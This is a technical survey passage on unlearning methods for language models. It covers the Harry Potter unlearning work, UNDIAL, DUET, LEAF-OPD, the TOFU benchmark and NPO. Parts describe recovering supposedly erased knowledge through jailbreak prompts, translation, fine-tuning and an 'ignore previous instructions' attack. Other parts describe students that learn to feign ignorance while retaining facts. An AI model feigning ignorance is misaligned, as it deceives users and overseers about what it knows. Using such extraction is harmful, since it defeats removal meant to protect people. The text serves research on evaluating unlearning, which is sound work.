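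Fabien Roger, also a coauthor of the first SDF paper, proposed a stricter test in the same discussion. Researchers would teach a model 100 false facts, fine-tune it to tell true from false using 50 of them, and see whether it can identify the other 50. The test resembles retraining on some unlearned facts to see whether others return. Unlike questions or debates, it trains the model directly to use any trace of a difference between the true facts and the false ones, so it should work even on a capable model that would otherwise answer as if the false facts were true. Roger thought the models in the original experiments would probably fail the test.

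## Unlearning Harry Potter by training on replacement predictions

Synthetic documents replace a fact with a falsehood that the researcher has chosen. A publisher who wants a model to forget a novel usually has no particular falsehood in mind, and would prefer that the model write as if it had never read the book. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to achieve this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, an open chat model from Meta, on predictions about altered versions of the Harry Potter books. The two Microsoft researchers then released the model so that others could test it for remaining knowledge of the books. Their method was one of the first to use SFT for unlearning in language models, and several later methods keep its central idea but get the predictions from other sources.

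### Finding a replacement for every word

Eldan and Russinovich saw two problems with the simpler approach of gradient ascent on the books. First, most words in a novel have little to do with its plot. If a passage has "Harry" after "Hello. My name is", lowering the probability of "Harry" mainly damages the model's ability to predict how people introduce themselves. Second, when a word does depend on the books, the next most likely word often reveals as much knowledge of them. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", lowering the probability of "Ron" raises the probability of "Hermione".

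They therefore wanted to label each token in the books with the token that a model not trained on the books would have predicted. No such model was available, so they combined two ways of approximating its predictions.

One way is to find out which words the books make more likely. They trained a copy of the model further on the books, about 2.1 million tokens, and on another million tokens of machine-written discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them. This copy completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even if nothing in the prompt mentions the books. A token whose logit is higher in the copy than in the original is probably specific to Harry Potter, so the method lowers it:

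$$z_{\mathrm{generic}} = z_{\mathrm{orig}} - \alpha \max(0,\; z_{\mathrm{copy}} - z_{\mathrm{orig}})$$

With $\alpha = 5$, the value they used, a token whose logit rose by 2 in the copy has its original logit lowered by 10, and tokens whose logits did not rise keep their original values. The formula changes little when the original model already knows a passage well, because further training hardly changes its predictions. It can also make a name from the books more likely. If the original model ranks Ron above Hermione and the copy reverses the order, the formula may lower only Hermione's logit, which increases Ron's probability.

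The other way is to change the names. GPT-4 listed distinctive terms in passages from the books and suggested a generic substitute for each. The resulting dictionary had about 1,500 entries, such as "Jon" for Harry, "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. The original model then processed the rewritten passages, and its predictions about Jon served as the predictions that a model with no knowledge of Harry Potter would make about Harry.

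The full method puts these predictions into the formula in place of the original ones:

$$z_{\mathrm{label}} = z_{\mathrm{swap}} - \alpha \max(0,\; z_{\mathrm{copy}} - z_{\mathrm{swap}})$$

Here $z_{\mathrm{swap}}$ comes from running the original model on the rewritten passage, and $z_{\mathrm{copy}}$ comes from running the copy on the passage with its real names. The token with the highest result becomes the label. SFT then trains the original model with the unaltered books as input and these labels as targets, so that it learns to continue text about Harry as it would continue text about Jon.

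Swapping names can teach the model to change a character's name halfway through a sentence. For example, if a sentence says that Harry walks up to someone and gives his name, the label for the name he gives would be "Jon". Eldan and Russinovich reduced this problem by leaving a distinctive term out of the loss after its first appearance in a block of text, and by lowering the logits of substitutes for terms that had already appeared.

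### One sentence worked through

Take the unfinished sentence "Harry studies", and suppose the vocabulary has only four words. The logits below are invented.

| Next word | Original, "Harry" | Copy, "Harry" | Original, "Jon" | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 4.0 | 4.2 | 2.2 | −7.8 |
| wizardry | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.5 | −12.5 |
| art | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| law | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The copy's logit for "magic" is only 0.2 higher than the original's, so the first formula, which compares the two, lowers it from 4.0 to 3.0 and "magic" stays the top prediction. Swapping the name also leaves "magic" on top, 0.2 ahead of "art", perhaps because the rest of the passage mentions wands repeatedly. Combining the two methods makes "art" the label. The copy's logit for "magic" exceeds the swapped one by 2.0, and subtracting five times that difference from the swapped logit gives −7.8. The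 original model gives "art" a probability of 0.085 after "Harry studies", so the SFT loss starts at 2.46 and training raises that probability.

In the real model, 120 training steps reduced the probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" from 22 percent to close to zero. The most likely next word was then "the", at 57 percent.

### Cost and scores

The final fine-tuning took about half an hour on four processors, compared with more than 184,000 processor-hours for pretraining Llama 2 7B. That half hour doesn't include training the copy or calling GPT-4.

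Eldan and Russinovich measured how much the model retained about Harry Potter using 300 prompts based on passages from the books. GPT-4 graded the completions. The familiarity score is the average over the prompts, with 1 point for a detail unique to Harry Potter, 0.2 for an unprompted fantasy theme and nothing for weaker hints. A second score uses 30 prompts and adds up the probability of next tokens that are specific to the books. The three benchmarks in the table test school science and common sense.

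| Training steps | Familiarity, completions | Familiarity, probabilities | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.290 | 0.244 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.663 |
| 20 | 0.040 | 0.062 | 0.431 | 0.569 | 0.676 |
| 60 | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.417 | 0.562 | 0.666 |
| 120 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.414 | 0.557 | 0.657 |

Most of the drop in familiarity came within the first 20 steps. After 120 steps, scores on all seven benchmarks had fallen by between 0.6 and 2.6 percentage points. Name swapping alone could reduce familiarity to the same level, but scores fell further on most benchmarks (HellaSwag fell to 0.54). Using the copy alone failed even on basic prompts, such as the one about Harry's best friends.

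After fine-tuning, the model still listed Hogwarts when asked for names of fictional schools, and it could still supply the books' insult for wizards with non-magical parents. Eldan and Russinovich warned that their tests might miss knowledge that a determined attacker could extract. They also doubted that the method would carry over to non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive names to swap and more ideas that do not depend on names.

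### What other researchers recovered

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, ran eight kinds of test on the released model. They measured a familiarity score of 0.09, 77 percent below the original model's, compared with a 98 percent drop in the first paper. Grading may account for some of the difference, since Eldan and Russinovich had found GPT-4 inaccurate as a judge and checked their final completions by hand.

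| Test | What the team did | Result for the unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| Other languages | Translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian | Still less familiar than the original, though both scored poorly |
| Jailbreaks | Two prompts, one about a grandmother who used to read the books aloud | Modest rise above 0.09 |
| Context | Put the opening lines of the first book, or a summary, in the prompt | Rise above 0.09 and a smaller gap to the original |
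| Further fine-tuning | LoRA on 800 or 8,000 sentences, about 1 or 10 percent of the books | Close to the untouched original after 8,000 |
| Trivia | 1,239 questions, with short answers or two options | Slightly better than the original on short answers, slightly worse with two options |
| Linear probes | Read the right option from the activations | As accurate as for the original on easy questions, slightly less on hard ones |
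| Comparison with a prompt | Told the original model to act as if it did not know the books | The prompt lowered the original's familiarity, but not to the unlearned model's level |
| Related subjects | About 50 prompts on each of five subjects | Less familiar than the original with four of them, including English mythology |

The trivia result is the most damaging. Lynch and colleagues suggest that the familiarity score favors the method, because a model scores highly only by producing words specific to Harry Potter, and the labels train it to avoid those words. Choosing between options A and B requires no such words. But this can't be the whole explanation, since short answers often do require them (one question asks for the name of Harry's owl). The training text was mostly narrative, so the model may have learned to avoid the names when continuing a story but not when answering a question.

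The fine-tuning result is harder to interpret because the 8,000 sentences came from the first three books and so retaught the model some of their content. The original model still did better after the same training. The probes don't reteach anything because they don't change the model's weights, but they test only recognition of the right option, not recall.

Direct questions in Russian drew out the unlearned knowledge better than translated story prompts did. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) gives examples in which, when asked in Russian who Harry Potter, Dumbledore and Snape are, the unlearned model identified all three. In *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, To and Le used automatically generated prompt endings to extract book-specific details from models that had passed earlier unlearning tests.

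### From one label to a whole distribution

The labels in this method discard most of the information in the swapped predictions. In the worked example, softmax turns the combined logits into probabilities of about 0.55 for "art" and 0.45 for "law". SFT on the single label pushes "art" toward 1 and "law" toward 0, although there is little evidence for preferring "art". Repeated across a book, this can teach the model made-up facts. When asked who Harry Potter is, the finished model answered that he was a British actor, writer and director. If the target were the whole distribution, training would stop once "art" reached 0.55, and the model would stay appropriately unsure.

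Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, made this change and also averaged over several names. For a passage $x$ about a person, let $x^{(i)}$ be the same passage with the $i$-th replacement name. The teacher's distribution is

$$p_{\mathrm{T}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{\mathrm{orig}}(y \mid x^{(i)})$$

with $N = 20$, and the student trains to minimize the KL divergence from it. An instruction tells the teacher to use what it knows about the substitute person. If the substitute's name appears among the predictions, its probability moves to the real name, which prevents the sudden changes of subject that had troubled the earlier method.

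Suppose the passage says that the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in a certain town. Twenty substitutes may have twenty different birthplaces, so no single town dominates the average. The student trained only on encyclopedia pages, with no refusals in the data, yet it answered more than 90 percent of questions about the forgotten people by saying it lacked the information. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the flatter distribution, which leaves room for answers such as "I don't know". However, a model retrained without the person would often make a confident wrong guess, and a teacher based on one name imitated such a model better.

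UNDIAL, the method with the lowered logit described at the start, obtains its distribution without changing any names. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, train on

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[-\sum_{t}\sum_i p^{\mathrm{adj}}_{t,i}\,\log p_\theta(i \mid x_{<t})\right], \qquad p^{\mathrm{adj}}_t = \mathrm{softmax}(z_t - \beta\, e_{x_t})$$

where $z_t$ are the original model's logits and $e_{x_t}$ is 1 for the token that really comes next and 0 for all others. The loss differs from the KL divergence only by a constant. Their main test used passages that GPT-Neo, a family of small open models, could reproduce from its training data. Extraction in the table measures how many three-token sequences in the model's continuations also occur in the original text. MAUVE measures how closely generated text resembles human text, with 1 the best score. The settings are numbers of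 epochs for gradient ascent and NPO, and values of $\beta$ for UNDIAL.

| Method (125-million-parameter model) | Setting | Extraction | MAUVE | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.202 | 0.718 | 0.503 |
| Gradient ascent | 3 | 0.092 | 0.119 | 0.489 |
| NPO | 1 | 0.114 | 0.685 | 0.515 |
| NPO | 2 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.421 |
| UNDIAL | 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 | 0.500 |
| UNDIAL | 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 | 0.499 |

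One epoch of NPO did as well as UNDIAL at the milder setting, but a second epoch ruined the model's text. UNDIAL doesn't require stopping training at exactly the right moment. On news articles, models trained with UNDIAL also stayed useful through a series of separate unlearning requests, while those trained with gradient ascent or NPO collapsed. At the stronger setting, UNDIAL still lowered MAUVE by more than a third, though the benchmark average barely changed.

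UNDIAL suits verbatim text better than facts, because it lowers the probability of only the token that appears in the forget set. Suppose a model gives Ron a probability of 0.60 as Harry's friend, Hermione 0.39 and everyone else 0.01. With $\beta = 3$, the target is 0.07 for Ron, 0.91 for Hermione and 0.02 for the rest. Most of Ron's probability moves to Hermione, who is also a correct answer. Training on a full distribution therefore does not by itself avoid the problem that Eldan and Russinovich found with gradient ascent.

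### A teacher under instructions

Chat models can produce replacement predictions more directly if someone asks them to. Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *DUET*, use the original model as the teacher and put an instruction in its prompt to respond as if it had never known about the Harry Potter books. The student gets the question alone and learns to match the teacher at the point where the answer begins:

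$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f \cup D_r}\left[\sum_{i \in C_K} h\big(z_i^{\theta}(x) - z_i^{\mathrm{orig}}(c, x)\big)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the instruction and $C_K$ contains the $K$ tokens with the highest teacher logits, where $K$ is usually 1,000. The Huber loss $h$ is quadratic for small differences and linear for large ones, so a few extreme logits cannot dominate it. The method applies the same loss to the retain set, assuming that the instruction hardly changes answers about other subjects.

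The training data doesn't need to include answers. For Harry Potter, it consisted of 100 questions totaling 1,319 tokens and a retain set of 914 tokens, while the books contain over a million tokens. The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B. The first two columns show overlap with the reference answers on a scale of 0 to 100, using 500 questions about Harry Potter and 100 about other subjects.

| Model | Harry Potter | Other subjects | MMLU |
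|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Original with the instruction | 4.5 | 80.1 | 61.5 |
| DUET | 6.0 | 78.3 | 61.5 |
| Refusal tuning | 37.8 | 75.3 | 60.5 |
| NPO with a KL retain loss | 33.6 | 80.3 | 59.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.9 |

Zhong and colleagues credit the advantage over refusal tuning to the richer training target, but their own variations support this only in part. In one experiment, a student trained to match a single logit ($K = 1$) forgot Harry Potter as thoroughly as one trained with $K = 1{,}000$, but scored 63 on other subjects, compared with 76. The additional logits therefore protected other knowledge without improving forgetting. The refusal-tuned model barely changed its answers about Harry Potter, which suggests that it had too little training for a fair comparison.

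The teacher's instruction strongly affects what the student forgets. Telling the teacher to answer no questions at all produced a student that still scored 25.6 on Harry Potter and only 50.5 on other subjects. An instruction that separates Harry Potter from other subjects gives the student an example of where forgetting should stop.

DUET was also the best overall on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. With Zephyr 7B, another open model, accuracy fell from 63.7 to 29.4 percent on biology and from 43.7 to 26.6 percent on cybersecurity, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. WMDP is a harder test than the familiarity score, because a model can't pass it just by avoiding distinctive words. But a student that has learned to act ignorant may also pick wrong answers to questions it could still answer correctly.

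### Correcting the student's own answers

DUET trains the student at the start of an answer, which leaves open what happens if the student gets past that point. Pang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF-OPD*, let the student write a whole answer and have the teacher supply probabilities at every position of it. As in Shenfeld's self-distillation, the student learns from text that it actually produces. The teacher's extra context is an instruction to withhold the information, and its weights stay fixed. The forget loss for a question $x$ and a student answer $y$ of $T$ tokens is

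$$L_f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f,\; y\sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\mathrm{T}}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

and the retain loss is the same without the instruction $c$. The main experiments swap the two distributions in the KL divergence, which made little difference when the teacher was good.

A teacher that refuses well on its own can still be bad at correcting a student. Suppose the student is asked about an invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, and answers that he was born in Kuwait City. At the first token, the teacher predicts "I'm sorry". But once the text reads "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in", the teacher is likely to predict "Kuwait" despite its instruction, because that is the natural way to continue the sentence.

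Pang and colleagues measure the strength of the correction as the average, over the tokens of such an answer, of

$$\log p_{\mathrm{T}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\mathrm{T}}(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t})$$

If the instruction lowers a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.3, that token contributes $\ln 3 = 1.10$ to the average. A teacher's average must be above 1 both for the whole answer and for its second half, and teachers that fall short are given a little SFT on refusing under the instruction. With Llama 2 7B on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, the overlap with the forgotten answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.74 after training with a weak teacher and 0.003 with a strengthened one.

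The table gives the main results for three benchmarks. RWKU tests knowledge of real celebrities, and MUSE-News uses BBC articles. All figures measure overlap with the reference answers, in percent.

| Benchmark and model | Forget set, before | Forget set, after | Retain set, before | Retain set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Llama 2 7B | 98.5 | 0.3 | 98.2 | 93.8 |
| TOFU, Qwen3 8B | 93.3 | 0.3 | 91.4 | 67.6 |
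| RWKU, Llama 3 8B | 76.9 | 16.0 | 87.6 | 77.1 |
| MUSE-News, Llama 2 7B | 63.9 | 25.6 | 55.2 | 32.5 |

The next-best method on RWKU left 24.2 percent on the forget set. The retain-set losses are substantial in two of the four rows. On TOFU, a Llama model retrained without the forgotten authors still overlaps with 41 percent of their answers, since some wording is easy to guess. A score near zero therefore shows that the student refuses much more consistently than a model that never learned about those authors would. *CUSE* (2026) applies the same kind of training to models that handle both images and text, again with a fixed copy of the original model as the teacher.

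### Learning to withhold

A teacher model instructed to withhold a fact still has that fact. Without its instruction, the strengthened teacher for TOFU reproduced the answers it was meant to forget with 93 percent overlap. The student starts from the same weights, and its loss falls to zero once its predictions match the teacher's, whether or not the fact has been erased. Pang and colleagues themselves describe what the student learns as withholding behavior.

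The sample answers in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) show how such a teacher might respond. Given an instruction of this kind, Llama 2 answered a prompt about Hermione's time-travel device by claiming never to have heard of such a thing, with stage directions for blinking innocently and giggling nervously. The paper lists this as a success, but a student that matches such answers learns to feign ignorance.

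A teacher with swapped names doesn't produce feigned ignorance, because its predictions are about someone else. But the trivia and probe results for the Harry Potter model show that this doesn't guarantee the knowledge is removed either. In both cases the student starts from the original weights, whereas a freshly initialized student can learn only from the teacher's outputs.

Distillation removes one weakness of prompting, which is that a user can override the instruction. When Zhong and colleagues told the models to ignore previous instructions, the prompted teacher's score on Harry Potter rose from 4.5 to 37.6, almost the original level, while DUET's rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. But DUET has no instruction in its prompt to ignore, so this attack is a weak test of what its weights contain. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests can't rule out that a model refuses on the surface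 but keeps the knowledge.

More varied attacks do recover some of the forgotten knowledge. On RWKU, LEAF-OPD lowered the score on direct questions from 70.3 to 5.9 percent, but on adversarial prompts only from 74.7 to 29.2 percent. Sampling several responses to the same question can be enough by itself to reveal a forgotten answer. *Leak@k*, presented at ICML in 2026, measures how likely this is and finds leaks across unlearning methods on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP.

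## Unlearning invented authors: the TOFU benchmark

Nobody could compare the Harry Potter model with a Llama 2 trained without the books, because no such model existed. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison practical in *TOFU* by inventing the facts that a model has to forget. Their Task of Fictitious Unlearning (TOFU) is a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models, and several likelihood-lowering methods owe their reputation to their TOFU scores.

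### Installing facts in order to remove them

GPT-4 wrote the biographies. For each author, the team fixed attributes such as birthplace, year of birth, genre and the parents' occupations, and GPT-4 turned these into 20 question-answer pairs. In an early version without fixed attributes, most of the authors were born between 1970 and 1980 and had words like "echoes" and "shadows" in their book titles. A model could have guessed many of these facts without training on them.

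The team then used ordinary SFT to teach models the facts, computing the loss only on the answers. After five passes through the data, the overlap between Llama 2 7B's answers and the reference answers had risen from 0.36 to 0.98, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Unlearning starts from this fine-tuned model. The forget set is 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors, which means 2, 10 or 20 people and 40, 200 or 400 questions. For each split, the team also fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on only the remaining authors. This retain model is what exact unlearning would produce. Building one for a real person would require a new pretraining run, and nobody could be sure of having found every document that mentions the person. The invented authors appear only in the fine-tuning data, so a short SFT run without the forget set is enough.

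TOFU was motivated by the case of a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and asks a company to delete what its model knows about them. Since a company would need to handle such requests cheaply, TOFU limits computation to an amount proportional to the size of the forget set. Using invented authors gives control over what the model knows about them, but it also means that the facts come from a brief round of SFT and may not behave like facts from pretraining.

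### The truth ratio

A model that no longer states a fact may still find the true answer more probable than a false one. To detect this, Maini and colleagues compare the probabilities of true and false answers. For the true answer they use a paraphrase, because SFT inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. GPT-4 also writes five false answers with the same sentence structure as the paraphrase. The truth ratio is

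$$R_{\mathrm{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_\theta(\hat{y}_k \mid x)^{1/|\hat{y}_k|}}{p_\theta(\bar{y} \mid x)^{1/|\bar{y}|}}$$

where $x$ is the question, $\bar{y}$ the paraphrase, $\hat{y}_k$ a false answer and $|y|$ the number of tokens in an answer. The exponents keep long answers from counting as improbable merely because they are long.

One question is which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. The paraphrased answer says her primary genre is historical fiction, and one false answer says it is romance. Suppose each answer has ten tokens and only the genre, counted as one token, differs. The model gives the nine shared tokens a joint probability of 0.5, the true genre 0.8 and each false genre 0.008. The whole answers then have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.004. Their tenth roots are 0.912 and 0.576, so the truth ratio is 0.63. A model that has never encountered Montenegro might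 give all six genres the same probability, which would make the ratio 1.

In this example, a hundredfold preference for the truth lowers the ratio only from 1 to 0.63, because the tenth root spreads the difference over all ten tokens. A ratio slightly below 1 can therefore mean a strong preference for the truth.

### Forget quality and model utility

The aim isn't a truth ratio of 1 on every question. Some facts are easier to guess than others, so the retain model's ratios vary, and a good unlearned model should have a similar spread. Maini and colleagues compute the ratio for every forget question in both models and compare the two sets of values with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test finds the largest gap $D$ between the two cumulative distributions. If 70 percent of one model's ratios are below 0.8 and only 40 percent of the other's are, $D$ is at least 0.3. With $n$ questions per model,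 the team's formula gives a p-value of about

$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

up to a maximum of 1. This p-value is the forget quality. It estimates how often a gap at least this large would arise by chance if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Researchers usually count a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

A high p-value means only that the test did not detect a difference between the models, and a test with few questions can easily miss one. By the formula, a gap of 0.25 gives a forget quality of 0.16 with 40 questions, $7 \times 10^{-6}$ with 200 and $3 \times 10^{-11}$ with 400, so the same defect would pass on the smallest split and fail badly on the others. Even before any unlearning, the fine-tuned model scores 0.0005 on the 1 percent split and about $10^{-19}$ on the 10 percent split, although it learned all the authors in the same way. Forget quality therefore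 cannot be compared across splits.

The test also pools the questions, so a model that retains some facts and has overcorrected on others could still match the retain model's overall distribution. And a model can fail even if it was never trained on the facts. Before any TOFU training, Llama 2 scored 0.003 on the 10 percent split and 0.03 on the 5 percent split, perhaps because it had not learned how the dataset's answers are phrased.

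Maini and colleagues warn that a model that produces gibberish may give true and false answers equally low probability and so pass the forget quality test, though a model with random weights failed when they checked. To catch broken models, they pair forget quality with a second score, model utility. It uses three measures: the probability of the right answer, the generated answer's word overlap with the right answer, and one minus the truth ratio (or zero if that is negative). They compute each one for the retained authors, real authors and general facts, then take the harmonic mean of the nine numbers.

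A single low score can sharply reduce the harmonic mean. If eight scores are 0.8 and one is 0.05, the harmonic mean is 0.30, whereas the ordinary average is 0.72. Utility also stays well below 1 for good models, because even the hundredfold preference in the example gives a score of only $1 - 0.63 = 0.37$ on the third measure.

### The first results

Maini and colleagues tried four kinds of fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B and on Phi-1.5, a smaller Microsoft model. In the table, $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the average SFT losses on the forget set and the retain set.

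| Method | Loss to minimize |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | $-L_f$ |
| Gradient difference | $-L_f + L_r$ |
| KL minimization | $-L_f + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{orig}} \,\Vert\, p_\theta)$ on retained data |
| "I don't know" answers | $L_{\mathrm{idk}} + L_r$ |

Gradient difference trains the model to keep giving the right answers about retained authors. The KL term instead keeps the model's whole distribution of predictions close to the original model's, including the mistakes. The last method pairs each forget question with one of 100 ways of declining to answer, and $L_{\mathrm{idk}}$ is the SFT loss on these pairs. The team calls this preference optimization, but it is refusal tuning. They also tried DPO itself and found it unstable.

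None of the four methods worked. On the 1 percent split, the models stayed useful, but forget quality never exceeded 0.01 with Llama or 0.001 with Phi. Doubling the number of passes did not get Phi over the 0.05 threshold. On the larger splits, any model that reached a high forget quality had already become unusable. After two passes of KL minimization, Llama answered a question about one author's career plans with a few sensible words followed by "running running running".

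The damage was worst for material close to the forget set. When the team used gradient difference on the 5 percent split, performance fell sharply on the retained authors and less on real authors, while general knowledge stayed about the same. In Kaplan's experiments on invented places, new facts likewise did the most harm to old facts about similar names. Methods that used retained data did better than gradient ascent alone, but still not well enough.

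### Why gradient ascent destroys a model

Gradient ascent minimizes $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which has no lower bound. Reducing an answer's probability from 1 to 0.01 lowers this loss by 4.6, and reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the loss by another 4.6, even though the model had already practically stopped giving the answer. Adding a retain loss helps only for a while, because the forget loss can keep falling until the decrease outweighs any damage to retained answers.

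Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the outcome catastrophic collapse. On the 1 percent split of TOFU, the forget quality of gradient ascent peaked at the sixth training step and then fell drastically. Stopping at the peak would help, but the team found no pattern in when the peak occurred.

### From preference training to NPO

Their remedy, NPO, comes from DPO. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, DPO minimizes

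$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{orig}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{orig}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more probable, relative to the original model, than the rejected one. A forget set supplies only rejected answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore delete the term for $y_w$ and double what is left. With $R = p_\theta(y \mid x)/p_{\mathrm{orig}}(y \mid x)$, the result is

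$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta\log R) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1 + R^\beta\big)$$

This loss cannot go below zero. As described at the start, its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2R^\beta/(1+R^\beta)$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this factor approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

How quickly the push fades depends on $\beta$ and on the length of the answer, because $R$ compares the probabilities of whole answers. The table is for a 50-token answer with $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting probability of 0.95 per token.

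| Probability per token | Ratio $R$ | Strength relative to gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| 0.60 | $10^{-10}$ | 0.18 |
| 0.30 | $10^{-25}$ | 0.006 |

At a probability of 0.60 per token, the model is very unlikely to reproduce the full answer, and NPO's gradient is less than a fifth the size of gradient ascent's.

For logistic regression, a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them in proportion to its logarithm. A model with only two possible answers shows why. Let $u$ be how far the log-odds of the forgotten answer have fallen after $t$ steps of size 1. Once the answer is improbable, each step of gradient ascent lowers the log-odds by about 1, so $u \approx t$. For NPO, each step is smaller by the factor above, which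 is roughly $2e^{-\beta u}$ when $R$ is small. Hence

$$\frac{du}{dt} \approx 2e^{-\beta u} \quad\Rightarrow\quad u \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + 2\beta t)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, gradient ascent lowers the log-odds by about 100 in 100 steps and 1,000 in 1,000 steps, while NPO lowers them by about 30 and 53 over the same numbers of steps. Neither method has an end point, but stopping late does much less harm with NPO.

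The weaker push has a cost. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) finds that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly than NPO does.

### How far NPO got

On TOFU with Llama 2 7B, variants of NPO came close to perfect forget quality on the 1 percent split and were the only methods to pass 0.05 on the 5 percent split. On the 10 percent split, only NPO with a retain loss passed 0.05 while keeping most of the model's utility. After adjusting the weight of the retain loss, Zhang and colleagues made the model forget 50 or even 90 percent of the invented authors, with forget quality above 0.05 and utility above 0.55.

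The main comparison plots each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked. Someone making a model forget a real person could not choose the epoch this way, because finding the peak requires a retain model. This choice probably favors the unstable methods most, so it doesn't explain NPO's lead.

Unexpectedly, raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved forget quality as well as utility, and only a much larger weight reduced forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of the answers while NPO removes the facts, so the model writes well-formed sentences with wrong names, as a retain model would. The low score of the untrained Llama 2 fits this explanation, since that model lacked both the facts and the form.

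*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that NPO still has the wrong target. The paper compares three answers to a question about a book by the invented author Edward Patrick Sullivan. The fine-tuned model gives the right title, the retain model gives a made-up title, "The X-Ray of Shadows", and a collapsed model repeats the word "keen". The fine-tuned model assigns these answers log-likelihoods of −0.007, −1.0 and −1.5. An objective that rewards unlikely text would therefore score the gibberish higher than the answer that exact unlearning gives. The retain model's likelihoods for the true answers also vary widely, so minimizing all of them cannot reproduce its behavior. Lu and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning to reward answers that a classifier does not trace back to the forgotten author's data.

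### A wider comparison

In the OpenUnlearning project, Dorna and colleagues, who include three of TOFU's authors, compared eight methods on the 10 percent split with Llama 3.2 1B, giving each method 27 tuning trials. Their forgetting score combines four measures of how poorly the model reproduces or recognizes the forgotten answers. Membership inference attacks use a model's confidence to guess whether a text was in its training data, and the privacy score is high when these attacks give similar results on the unlearned and retain models. The utility score combines TOFU's utility measure with a check for gibberish. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the forgetting, privacy, and utility scores.

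| Method | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain model | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Refusal tuning | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
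| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.009 |

SimNPO is a version of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model and divides the answer's log-probability by its length. AltPO makes the true answer less likely and trains the model to give plausible false ones. Teaching false answers is less of a problem for invented authors than for real people. RMU targets the model's internal activations instead of its answers.

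Gradient difference gets three times the retain model's forgetting score but provides almost no privacy. Its answers about the forgotten authors are so much worse than the retain model's that an attacker could tell which authors it had unlearned. NPO also forgets too much, though less severely.

The ranking depends heavily on the privacy score. Without it, the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility would put gradient difference first, SimNPO sixth and the retain model just behind, even though the retain model is the standard that all the methods are meant to reach. Dorna and colleagues used that two-part mean to choose each method's settings, because a developer would have no retain model. They may therefore have chosen settings that make NPO and other methods forget too much, so the table is weak evidence that SimNPO is better than a well-tuned NPO.

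Refusal tuning has the lowest forgetting score, 0.08. The model has learned to output "I don't know", but the team measured the true answers directly and found them almost as available as before.

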